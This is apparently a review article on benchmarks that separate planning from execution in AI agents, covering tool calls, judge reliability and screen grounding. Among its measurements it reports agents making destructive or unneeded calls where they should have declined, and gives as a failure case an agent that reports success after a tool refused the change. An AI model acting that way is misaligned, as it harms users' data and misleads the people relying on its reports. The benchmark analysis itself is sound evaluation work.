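On the shared tasks, all 12 models were better at choosing the next step than at planning the whole task, by an average of 34 percentage points. The gap was small for the strongest models and very large for the weaker ones. GPT-4o usually chose the right next step but could rarely plan a whole task correctly. GPT-5's most common error in whole plans was violating a constraint (16.4% of plans), while in next steps it was faulty logic (16.3%).

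The two scores are not on the same scale, however. Whole plans average about 12 steps. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each step right, it would write a correct 12-step plan about 20% of the time, not 80%. One likely reason is that the judge grades next steps more strictly. It is told to be a harsh critic of next steps and to treat even a potential error as an error, but to consider whether a whole plan would solve the task. If next steps were graded as leniently as whole plans, the gap between the two scores would probably be wider.

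The next-step score also measures some execution, because the model has to write a real tool call and the judge checks its arguments strictly. An agent that correctly chose to update the auditors' meeting but entered the wrong time, 13:00, would lose the point.

### Irrelevant tools, broken tools and impossible tasks

Adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's whole-plan score by 22 points, from 77.3% to 55.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 7. Next-step scores changed much less, with GPT-5's falling by about 7 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model writing a whole plan has many chances to pick a wrong tool, and one bad choice can spoil later steps.

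Part of the fall comes from the grading rule, which requires the judge to count any use of an added tool as an error, even if it does no harm. In one published case, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan to trace sightings of an invasive fish. After the researchers added the useless tools, it stated the same strategy but included a call to one of them, which looks up the classification of marine species. The grade dropped from 1 to 0, though the extra call might only have wasted a little time. GPT-5 used the added tools 115 times in its whole plans, more than any other model. If that count covers all 750 of these plans, the rule could account for at most 15 of the 22 points.

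In the broken-tool cases, Sun and colleagues regard switching to a designated substitute as the best response. Gemini 3 Pro did this in 78.0% of cases and GPT-4o in 42.3%. But the judge also accepts any other tool that could reasonably solve the problem, and GPT-4o chose one of those in another 46.3% of cases. Counting both responses reduces the difference between the models from 36 points to 8.

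The unsolvable tasks fall into four groups of 100. GPT-5 declined 80 of the tasks with contradictory constraints, 75 of those with a necessary tool removed, and 89 of those with a missing image. It declined only 40 of the tasks that depended on private information it didn't have, such as an email address the user had mentioned in a phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 19 of the private-information tasks and 16 of those with a tool removed. A model that fails to detect missing information can still produce a plan that reads well, with a placeholder where the email address should be.

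### How reliable the judge is

Sun and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with their own on 720 answers, 60 from each model. The verdicts matched on 92.2% of the answers. Most disagreements were over answers that the judge passed and the human review failed, which made up about one in ten of all the answers the judge passed.

Errors of this size matter when two models have similar scores. The human reviewers passed 86.7% of GPT-5's answers and 78.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's, a lead of 8 points. Under the judge's grading, the lead was only 3 points. The judge overrated its own answers by 3.3 points, but it overrated those of most other models by at least as much, so it doesn't appear biased towards its own answers. GPT-5's lead of 3.2 points over Gemini 3 Pro on whole plans is too small to rank them with much confidence.

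The judge also relies heavily on the reference solution. Without it, agreement with the human reviewers fell to 80.8%. A judge that relies on one solution may reject other valid plans. This one was instructed to accept any plan that would work, and it mostly did. It accepted 92.6% of the 54 answers that the reviewers considered correct but different from the reference, compared with 98.1% of the 213 that followed the reference. There were about four wrong rejections in each group, so a correct answer that differed from the reference was roughly four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

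Sun and colleagues classify PlanBench as a test that matches a plan against a single correct answer. The six-step Blocksworld plan shows that this is wrong. When formal rules are available, a checker handles alternative plans better than a judge given a reference plan.

### Whether a plan that scores well also runs well

A judge that only reads a plan can miss reasons it would fail. The whole-plan prompt includes an instruction to assume that every tool works, and it lets the model describe an argument that depends on an earlier result, such as "the list of frames from step 1", without supplying it. A plan to find the auditors' meeting, update it and read the calendar back would presumably pass the judge, but it would fail when carried out if only the organiser could change the time and the tool's description didn't mention this. A formal checker has the same weakness when its rules are incomplete.

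Sun and colleagues tested whether their scores were related to execution, using 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, and 200 from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. Three models each did every task without a plan, with a plan they had written first, and with a revised version of that plan. Gemini 3 Pro graded the first plan, marked its error types and explained what was wrong, and the model that had written the plan then revised it once.

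| Test and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan | Plans judged correct, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 61.5% → 84.5% |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 75.5% → 88.0% |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 81.5% → 92.0% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 35.0% → 65.5% |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 32.5% → 62.5% |
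| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 43.0% → 83.5% |

The ToolSandbox figures measure how closely the run resembled a successful one, and the τ²-bench figures are average rewards. Revised plans did better than first plans in all six comparisons, so the critic was finding faults that affected the agent's results when it acted.

The improvement is weaker evidence for the planning score itself. The critic had hidden information about the solution, including a valid sequence of actions for τ²-bench. It was told not to reveal any of this, but explaining what is wrong with a plan can easily hint at what would be right. The critic also wasn't compared with one that had the same information but didn't use the six error types, so the improvement might come from informed advice of any kind.

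The planning scores also rose much more than the task results did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct nearly doubled, while the average reward rose from 0.62 to 0.69. On ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B's first plans scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, but the two models did equally well when carrying out their plans. A more direct test would leave the plans unrevised and check whether plans the judge passed succeed more often than plans it failed, using the same model and tasks of similar difficulty.

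### Predicting the next action in a recorded run

Next-action tests avoid some of these problems because the model sees real or simulated results before it chooses. They also let the evaluator ask a question at every step of a run. But the average score can hide a failure. If a model would choose wrongly only at the first step of a ten-step task, it scores 90%, because the evaluator puts it back on the correct path before the next question, whereas an agent carrying out the task would have to continue from its mistake.

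Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, showed how much an agent's first move can matter. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, where some first moves looked attractive but led away from the answer. Agents that judged one step at a time often made these moves and rarely recovered, while agents that looked a few steps ahead did better. When the researchers forced the correct first move, the strategies performed equally well, and when they forced a bad one, all of them failed. The environments were tidy and fully known, and agents may find it easier to turn back in less rigid ones.

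A recorded run may also put the model in a situation it would never have reached on its own. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote many of the trajectories, including the tools' replies, under instructions that every call must succeed. So except in the broken-tool cases, the tested model usually takes over a run in which nothing has gone wrong. Real agents often have to continue from their own mistakes, and the running-sum experiments showed that a history containing errors can make further errors more likely.

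More than one plan can be valid at each step, but tests that compare an answer with the recorded action give credit for only one. An agent that opens a menu where the recorded user pressed a shortcut gets no credit. This is one reason SeeAct, an agent for websites, scored lower on recorded pages than on live ones.

Replay extends the idea to a whole recording. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents still plan sensibly when software hides private information on the screen, for instance with black boxes. It uses 241 trajectories from phones and desktop computers, with 4,080 screenshots in total. The protocol removes the grounding component, so nothing gets clicked. The model plans a step from each screenshot, then receives the next screenshot in the recording as though it were the result. GPT-5 compares each plan with the one the same model wrote from the uncovered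 screenshots and rates their similarity in meaning from 0 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans were the most consistent, and on phones the closed models came close to the passing mark of 3.

With replay, every model sees the same screens in the same order, and a missed click can't affect the score. But each new screenshot shows the result of the recorded agent's action, not the model's. If the model planned to open the settings and the recording shows a search page, it has to continue from a step it didn't choose. Comparing two versions of the same model's plan partly corrects for this, since both face the same mismatch. But the score then measures only whether the plan stayed the same, so a model can get full marks by repeating a bad plan and will lose points if it improves its plan. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the score as an offline proxy, not a measure of task success.

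## Tool use: choosing a call and writing it correctly

The Agent Planning Benchmark gives each tool call a single grade, so a call with the right tool but a wrong argument fails. Other benchmarks divide the call into parts and score some of them separately.

### The parts of a tool call

To move the auditors' meeting, an agent has to get six things right. Each can fail while the others succeed.

| Decision | Example of a failure | How a test can detect it |
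|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | The agent replies that it has moved the meeting but never calls a tool | Look for a call in the trajectory |
| Which tool | It creates an event instead of updating one | Compare the tool's name with the reference |
| In what order | It tries to update the event before searching for it | Check that each input was available when the agent used it |
| With which arguments | It enters 13:00 | Compare the values with accepted ones |
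| In what format | It leaves out a bracket, so the harness can't run the call | Try to parse the call |
| What to do with the result | The calendar refuses the change, but the agent reports success | Compare the final answer with what the tool returned |

If choosing the tool counts as planning and filling in its arguments counts as execution, the first three decisions are planning and the next two are execution. The last is mostly verification. The decisions also affect one another. The update tool needs the event's identifier, which only the search tool returns, so an agent that skips the search will probably get an argument wrong.

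### Comparing a call with accepted answers

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes what has become the standard test of tool calls. For single requests, a program parses the model's call into a tree of the tool's name, argument names and values, then compares each part with the accepted answers. No tool has to run, so the method works for thousands of functions.

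The comparison ignores differences that don't matter. According to *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026), it tolerates changes in argument order, spacing and formatting, and it allows for default values. These two calls would therefore get the same grade:

`update_event(id="E17", start="15:00")`

`update_event( start = "15:00", id = "E17" )`

A call with 13:00 would fail. Free text is harder to grade this way because two differently worded invitations can be equally good. *CONFETTI* (2025) uses a similar tree but gives text arguments partial credit based on how well they agree with the reference.

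BFCL's categories help separate the decisions. In the "simple" category the model sees one tool and has to call it once. In "multiple" it sees several tools and has to pick one, and in "parallel" it has to make several calls. A model that does well on "simple" and badly on "multiple" probably has trouble choosing tools, if the requests are otherwise about equally hard. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that no call in these categories depends on the result of another, so they don't test order.

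Another category tests whether the model avoids calling a tool when none fits the request. The checker only looks for the absence of a call, so a model that doesn't respond at all can score well, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) notes. In a spoken version of the test, one voice system scored zero because it called the only available function on all 240 prompts.

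### Checking what the calls did

Patil and colleagues found that the best models did well on single requests but had more trouble with memory, changing circumstances and long tasks. BFCL's later multi-turn tests therefore check the outcome of the calls. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined the code of release 2026.3.23 to see how these checks work.

The model acts on simulated services, such as a file system or a trading account, while a scripted user makes several requests in a row. After each request, the checker runs a reference solution on a second copy of the services. The model passes if both copies have the same visible state and the model's results include every result from the reference calls. In two of the four categories, one turn lacks a necessary function or detail, and the model should not make a call until the next turn supplies it.

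Unlike a comparison of parsed calls, this method can accept a plan that differs from the reference, such as deleting the meeting and creating a new one. But the checker also ignores unnecessary calls, including risky ones. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore added a stricter score, which fails a conversation if the model repeats a write that changes the state again or makes a destructive call that the reference doesn't contain. They count a call as destructive if it deletes or overwrites data, affects other people, moves money or acts in the physical world.

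| Model | Official multi-turn score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 under the official rule but lower under the stricter one. Many of its extra destructive calls came when it should have declined. It made 48 of these calls in the 200 ordinary conversations and 104 in the 200 conversations that withheld a function, where models often substituted a different function.

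The official score also penalises caution. The scripted user never answers questions, so an agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a file fails the turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added simple scripted answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, mostly from clarifying questions. Models that rarely asked questions showed no measurable gain.

These scores cover only the multi-turn part of BFCL. Version 4 also tests web search, memory and format handling, according to the documentation for EvalScope, a package for running benchmarks.

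### Skipped calls and ignored results

A model can call a tool correctly and then ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests this with 1,000 questions from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needs a tool that returns a different value from the one it has likely memorized. An answer with the memorized value suggests that the model ignored the tool. The other 250 are control questions that the model should answer directly, although the same tools are available.

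In the test, the model first decides whether to call a tool. If it makes a valid call, the harness adds the prepared reply and asks for a final answer, with no further calls allowed. A rule-based program and two language models then label the response by majority vote. On questions that need a tool, the model can fail by skipping the call, ignoring the result or adding invented information. On control questions, the main failure is a needless call.

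The table shows six of the 19 models. The "clean use" column gives the share of tool-required questions on which the model called the tool and used the result faithfully. The next column is that share divided by the share of questions on which the model didn't skip the call.

| Model | Clean use | Clean use, given a call (derived) | Skipped call | Ignored result | Needless call on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
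| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 97.9% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 94.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 92.2% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 97.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 82.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 59.6% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen2.5-72B have nearly the same clean-use score for different reasons. Qwen skipped more calls but used the results of the calls it made more reliably. For 18 of the 19 models, skipping the call was the most common failure on questions that needed a tool. Invented information was rare, at 2.4% or less for every model.

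Llama-3.1-70B called tools on most questions that didn't need one, yet "skipped" about a quarter of the calls it should have made. Format errors may partly explain this apparent contradiction. Soni counts a response as a skip if it contains no valid call that the harness executed, so a malformed call gets the same label as a decision not to call.

The labels also depend on how they are assigned. The rule-based program alone put Grok 4.3's clean use at 80.7%, nearly 6 points below the majority vote, because fixed rules can miss a faithful paraphrase. Under the rules alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls about 2 points behind Qwen2.5-72B.

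### Choosing tools and filling in their arguments

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores tool selection and arguments separately on 5,670 requests involving 1,228 tools. A typical task needs three to ten calls. In *parallel* tasks the calls are independent, while in *sequential* tasks each call uses the output of an earlier one.

Each parallel task comes with two requests that require the same calls. The simple request states which functions and values the user needs, while the hard request only implies them, for instance by asking for "hotels with good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. The arrows in the table below run from simple to hard requests.

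| Model | Exactly the right set of tools | Share of necessary tools chosen | Arguments correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% → 44.5% | 85.5% → 66.8% | 83.9% → 79.4% | 90.5% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% → 44.2% | 85.4% → 65.2% | 83.5% → 78.5% | 91.1% → 49.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% → 32.1% | 87.6% → 66.6% | 87.2% → 77.2% | 90.2% → 44.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% → 15.5% | 82.5% → 58.9% | 81.9% → 62.6% | 83.4% → 38.0% |

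The first column exaggerates the difference between selection and arguments, because a single missing or extra tool fails the whole set. The second column gives a fairer comparison. There, Claude 4 lost about 19 points in selection and 4.5 in arguments, so indirect requests mainly made it harder to choose tools. GPT-5 mini lost about 24 points in selection and 19 in arguments, so indirect requests made both harder.

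The argument score probably leaves out tools that the model failed to choose. On hard requests, the score is higher than the share of necessary tools chosen, which would be hard to explain if every missing tool counted as having wrong arguments. If so, the score measures how well models fill in the calls they chose to make, and these may be the easier ones.

GPT-5 mini answered at least 22% of the hard requests correctly without choosing the reference set of tools. It may have made harmless extra calls, reached the answer with different tools, or answered from memory.

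He and colleagues don't score the order of tool calls separately in their main results, but the sequential tasks provide some evidence about it. Claude 4 chose the exact set of tools in 81.9% of sequential tasks, 2.7 points lower than in simple parallel tasks. It scored 77.5% on arguments, 6.4 points lower than in the parallel tasks. Passing one tool's output to the next may have been harder for it than choosing the tools, although the sequential and parallel groups contain different tasks.

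The harness can also make the right choice impossible by leaving out necessary tools. When the search program retrieved 20 tools once per request, Claude 4's exact-set score on hard requests fell to about 3%, because the program found fewer than 60% of the necessary tools. The score recovered to 47.2% when the agent could search again before each step. In the Agent Planning Benchmark, Sun and colleagues tested a different problem by adding irrelevant tools to a list that still included the right one.

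### Searching through 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes searching for tools part of the task. The benchmark contains 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. Despite its name, it doesn't use PlanBench's block-stacking problems. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine calls. At each turn, the agent can search for tools, call one it has found, or answer, with a limit of 100 turns.

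Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Liu and colleagues also recorded how often each model made an invalid call, which includes using a tool it hadn't retrieved, giving mismatched arguments and relying on information it hadn't obtained. Across the ten models, the correlation between this rate and accuracy was −0.443, so the rate accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in accuracy. With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

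Results for individual models also show that valid calls don't necessarily bring a model closer to the answer. Qwen3-14B made fewer invalid calls than GPT-5.4 (3.9% compared with 6.3%) but solved only 0.9% of the tasks. Accuracy was much more closely related to how many new types of information a model discovered through its searches, with a correlation of 0.902.

To find out where runs went wrong, Liu and colleagues counted a call as progress if it was valid and produced information needed on any working route to the answer. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the model made some progress, then took a step that didn't help and never made progress again.

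In failed runs, the model had already retrieved at least one tool that would have advanced the task before 78.0% of its unhelpful calls. Models favoured tools from their latest searches, but many of the useful ones came from earlier searches. These are mostly planning failures, even though every call may be well formed.

Liu and colleagues also replaced some useful tools with broken ones, always leaving at least one working route. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4% when only the longest route remained. Tools that failed silently, such as one that returned "tuna" as the status of a refund, did the most damage. Agents tried to use values from unreliable tools as arguments in later calls more often after silent failures than after explicit error messages.

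An agent's score for using tool results depends on what the test rewards. ToolFailBench treats surprising tool replies as correct, so the model should trust them. PlanBench-XL includes some worthless replies that the model has to reject. An agent that trusts every reply would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

### Supplying the plan or removing the user

The benchmarks discussed so far score parts of the same run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead runs the same tasks under different conditions. In its telecom tasks, an agent helps a simulated customer whose phone isn't working. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can operate the phone, for example by turning off airplane mode.

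| Setting | What the agent receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Its own tools and the company's policy | Find the problem, choose the steps and guide the customer |
| No user | A summary of the problem, the conditions for success and all the tools | Choose the steps and carry them out |
| Correct plan | The full sequence of calls for both agent and customer | Make its own calls and get the customer to do the rest |

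GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in the default setting and o4-mini solved 42%. Without a user, their success rates were 18 and 25 points higher, respectively, which is how much they lost by having to work through another person. Giving both models the correct plan also helped, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1. The gain over the default setting estimates how much they lost by having to work out the steps themselves.

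Both comparisons change more than one thing. Without a user, the agent doesn't have to guide anyone, but it also gets a summary of the problem and no longer has to question the customer, which may account for some of the 18 and 25 points. The simulated customers also make mistakes. A manual review of 50 telecom conversations found three in which a customer error made the task impossible.

When an agent is given a correct plan, its score depends on how well it reconciles the plan with its other instructions, as well as on how well it works with the customer. Barres and colleagues wrote a second policy document with more detailed procedures for solving each type of problem. This document slightly improved results in the default and no-user settings but lowered them when the agent already had the correct plan. They suspect the extra instructions confused the agent.

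Removing the user raised success by 30–40 points on short tasks but by less than 20 on long ones, so communication wasn't the only obstacle. In the default setting, success was close to zero on tasks with more than seven actions. Sierra, the company that developed the benchmark, has since corrected many of its tasks, so new scores may not be comparable with these.

### When the required format lowers the score

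Most tool calls use a strict format such as JSON, which puts names and values inside brackets and quotation marks. A model may choose the right tool and still fail because the harness can't read its output. In Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, Phi-4-mini scored zero in every category because the program that decodes its responses found no calls in them. We can learn very little from that score about whether the model can choose a function.

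A format can also make a model's choice of tool worse. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) let models name tools in ordinary language, and accuracy rose from 69.1% to 87.5%. The method also made tool selection a separate step, so the improvement may not come from the format alone.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three models on grade-school maths problems to see whether asking for JSON or enforcing it lowers accuracy. Asking for JSON in the prompt had little effect or helped. Enforcing the format, by blocking every token that would break its grammar, lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. *FlowMind* (2026) found that enforced JSON also made small models much worse at function calling.

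A likely reason is that strict formats can leave no room for written reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini had to submit its answers to difficult maths problems through a function call. It filled in the arguments without first writing out its reasoning, and got 10% of the answers right. When the call was optional, it mostly answered in text and got 57% right.

If this explanation is correct, the drop in performance should disappear when the model can reason first. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) supports this with experiments in which models reasoned freely about a word puzzle and then wrote the answer in a required format. Qwen3.5-9B scored 86.8% with plain-text answers, 89.6% with JSON and 91.6% with JSON and enforced constraints. Most of these experiments used maths or word problems, so the size of the effect on real tool calls is less certain. They do suggest that an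 evaluator should let a model reason before it writes a call. Otherwise, the evaluator may mistake a format problem for a bad decision.

### Three explanations for one wrong argument

The hardest errors to classify are wrong arguments in otherwise correct calls. When the agent enters 13:00 instead of 15:00, there are at least three possible explanations:

- It noted 15:00 but copied the time incorrectly. This is an execution error.
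- It assumed that 15:00 was the time in the auditors' city, two hours ahead, and converted it. It did what it intended but misread the goal.
- The tool expected a time in the calendar's own time zone, and the agent guessed the zone instead of looking it up. The plan lacked a step.

The final call is identical in all three cases, but benchmarks classify it differently. *ToolMATH* (2026) has one category for formatting errors, such as missing fields and values of the wrong type, and another for faulty reasoning. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) divides a call into stages and attributes the failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

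| Benchmark | How it treats a wrong argument |
|---|---|
| BFCL, single requests | The whole call fails |
| TRAJECT-Bench | The argument score falls, while the tool-selection score stays the same |
| ToolMATH | A wrong type is a formatting error, but a wrong value of the right type is not |
| ToolRobustBench | An error in filling in parameters, unless an earlier stage failed |
| PlanBench-XL | An invalid call if the argument doesn't match or the agent never obtained the input |
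| ToolFailBench | No separate label |
| Agent Planning Benchmark | The answer fails a test of planning |

These rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. Suppose 100 runs fail, 40 with a wrong tool and 60 with a wrong argument, and each of the three explanations accounts for 20 of the wrong arguments. A benchmark that counts every wrong argument as an execution error would attribute 60% of the failures to execution. Classifying the errors by cause would attribute only 20% to execution and 80% to planning, if a misread goal counts as a planning error. A developer who trusted the first figure might spend months making the model copy values more carefully, which could prevent at most 20 of the 100 failures.

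A program can identify some missing lookups. PlanBench-XL's environment records the information each agent has obtained, so it can detect calls that rely on something the agent never looked up. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count these calls and those with mismatched arguments together as invalid, and report the total as a measure of execution quality. Distinguishing a copying error from a misread goal is harder, because the agent had the necessary information in both cases.

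## Computer control: deciding what to click and finding it on the screen

An agent with a calendar tool can change an event by naming it, but an agent that works through the screen has to find the event and put the pointer on it. In 2024 and 2025, researchers who tested deciding what to click separately from finding it on the screen reported that finding it was the main obstacle. By mid-2026, they mostly attributed failures to agents forgetting requirements and skipping checks.

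### From screenshot to click

Suppose an agent has changed the start time of the auditors' meeting to 15:00 and now has to save the event. The next action goes through four stages:

1. The harness sends the model a screenshot of the calendar.
2. The model decides what to do and describes it, for example "click the Save button in the event window".
3. The same model or a second one turns the description into coordinates, such as 1,212 pixels from the left edge and 640 from the top.
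4. The harness clicks on that point and takes a new screenshot.

Stage 2 is planning and stage 3 is grounding. If the model decides to click "New event", its plan is wrong. If it decides to click "Save" but gives coordinates that fall on the "Delete" button next to it, the plan is right and the grounding is wrong.

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, define an action by three values: the element, the operation (such as click or type) and any text to enter. For entering the new time, the values would be the start-time field, "type" and "15:00". A simple program could extract the operation and the text from the model's description fairly reliably, but finding the right element was much harder.

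The SeeAct agent decides what to do from a screenshot because the code behind a web page is long and cluttered. One page in the SeeAct paper has 423 elements and takes about 186,000 tokens to represent as code, compared with 1,445 as an image. But the image doesn't list the page's buttons, so the agent also needs a way to match the model's words to a place on the page.

### Scoring a click by whether it lands in the box

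A grounding test supplies the intention, so the model only has to find the target. Each item consists of a screenshot, a description of one element and a rectangle that marks where the element is. The model returns a point (*x*, *y*), which counts as a hit if

left ≤ x ≤ right and top ≤ y ≤ bottom

The score is the share of clicks that land inside the target. If the Save button extends from 1,180 to 1,260 horizontally and from 620 to 650 vertically, a click at (1212, 640) is a hit. A click at (1212, 655) misses by five pixels and scores zero, the same as a click in the opposite corner of the screen.

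ScreenSpot-Pro applies this rule to high-resolution screenshots of professional software, where many targets are tiny. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists a score of 76.6% for its 27-billion-parameter model, and 81.5% when the model can zoom in. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro gains much more from zooming, rising from 65.3% to 80.7%. Many of its misses without zoom were probably due to the targets being small, since zooming in doesn't help a model decide what to look for.

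Scores also depend on the test. Alibaba's model hits 97.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier test, but only 70.0% on UI-Vision, which uses desktop software. Even at 97.5%, an agent that never retries has a 47% chance of making 30 clicks without a miss. In practice, an agent sees the next screenshot and can try again.

Some descriptions also require the model to do part of the planning. *MMBENCH-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of description in the grounding part of its benchmark. A basic description gives an element's appearance or position, such as a circular icon with a magnifying glass. An advanced one gives its purpose, such as "Search some latest posts", so the model has to work out which element serves that purpose. The best model tested, UI-TARS-72B-DPO, found 78.6% of the Windows targets from basic descriptions but 51.8% from advanced ones.

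Rewording an instruction can change whether a model finds the right element, even when the meaning stays the same. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested their model on 564 elements with four equivalent instructions for each. The model found 75.3% of the elements with at least one of the instructions but only 60.5% with all four, so for about 15% of the elements, success depended on the wording. In a working agent, the planner writes the instructions, so a planner and a grounder that both do well on their own tests may still work badly together.

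AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks on Android phones, provides an overall goal for each task and a short instruction for each step, so evaluators can vary how much the model has to decide. A model told to "tap the start time" only has to carry out that step, while a model told to "move the auditors' meeting to Thursday at 15:00" also has to work out that the start time comes next.

The difference in accuracy between the two conditions estimates how much accuracy the model loses when it has to plan. It probably overestimates the loss if the checker accepts only the recorded action. A model given only the goal might reasonably change the date before the time, and the checker would count this as an error if the recording changed the time first. The step-level instruction leaves much less room for valid alternatives.

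### SeeAct and the human who clicked

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues used a human to separate planning from grounding in SeeAct. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, described each action. The researchers then compared four ways of finding the element it meant:

- **Attributes:** GPT-4V gives the element's text and type, and a program searches the page for a match.
- **Image labels:** The harness draws labelled boxes around likely elements, and GPT-4V names a label.
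- **Text choices:** A smaller model picks the 50 likeliest elements, and GPT-4V chooses among them from their text.
- **Human:** An annotator identifies the element that GPT-4V meant.

They tested each method on recorded web pages, using 30 tasks from each of three test sets. They also ran the best automatic method and the human one on live websites, replacing any of the 90 tasks that no longer worked.

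| Grounding method | Correct steps, recorded pages | Whole tasks, recorded pages | Whole tasks, live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 12.1–19.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Image labels | 13.9–23.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Text choices | 32.7–42.0% | 3.3% | 37.8% |
| Human | 61.9–65.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |

Zheng and colleagues summarised the gap between the human and the best automatic method as 20–25 percentage points. That figure fits single steps on recorded pages, where the gap was 20, 23 and 32 points in the three test sets. On live websites, the gap in completed tasks was 13 points (12 of 90 tasks).

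SeeAct still failed 44 of the 90 live tasks when a human found the elements for it. Poor grounding can't have caused many of those failures, so poor choices of action probably already caused more of SeeAct's failures than poor grounding did. The paper's emphasis on grounding makes more sense for single steps, where the human's help made a larger difference.

Some grounding errors came from the harness. The researchers examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but image labels had led to the wrong element. In 54, the target had no label, and GPT-4V made one up instead of reporting that it was missing. In the other 46, GPT-4V found the right box but matched it with the wrong label.

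The table also shows how much testing on recorded pages can understate success, since only the recorded actions count as correct. With text choices, SeeAct completed 3.3% of the tasks on recorded pages and 37.8% on live ones, where it could also correct its mistakes.

FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model trained on similar recordings, did better than the text-only GPT-4 on recorded pages (4.4% compared with 1.1%) but worse on live websites (8.9% compared with 13.3%). Allowing one wrong action per recorded task still left the recorded scores far from the live ones. FLAN-T5-XL rose to 24.4%, nearly three times its live score, while SeeAct with text choices reached only 12.2%, a third of its live score.

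### Changing the grounder or the planner

MMBench-GUI also includes 719 tasks that an agent completes within a single application. Wang, Wu and colleagues used them to compare the effect of a better grounder with that of a better planner. UGround and UI-TARS, in the table below, are small models trained to work with screens. The scores are for runs of up to 50 steps.

| Planner | Grounder | Grounder's score on the grounding test | Tasks completed |
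|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 2.9% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | UGround-V1-7B | 65.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 26.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.3% | 23.0% |

Replacing GPT-4o's grounding with UI-TARS's, while keeping GPT-4o as the planner, raised the success rate by 17 points, to 2.8 times its earlier level. Replacing UI-TARS's planning with GPT-4o's, while keeping UI-TARS for grounding, raised the rate by less than 4 points, or a factor of 1.15. In the MMBench-GUI paper, Wang and colleagues concluded that grounding was the primary bottleneck.

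However, the two changes were very different in size. The new grounder took over grounding from GPT-4o, which could hardly find anything on the screen. The other change replaced one working planner with another, and the benchmark doesn't score planning separately, so we can't tell how much better the new planner was. The experiment is good evidence that an agent needs a competent grounder, but it can't show that grounding generally matters more than planning.

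Once the grounder was competent, small differences in its grounding score no longer predicted task success. UGround scored slightly higher than UI-TARS on the grounding test, but GPT-4o completed slightly fewer tasks with UGround. Even the best combination failed on 73% of the single-application tasks and 91% of a separate set of tasks that involved several applications.

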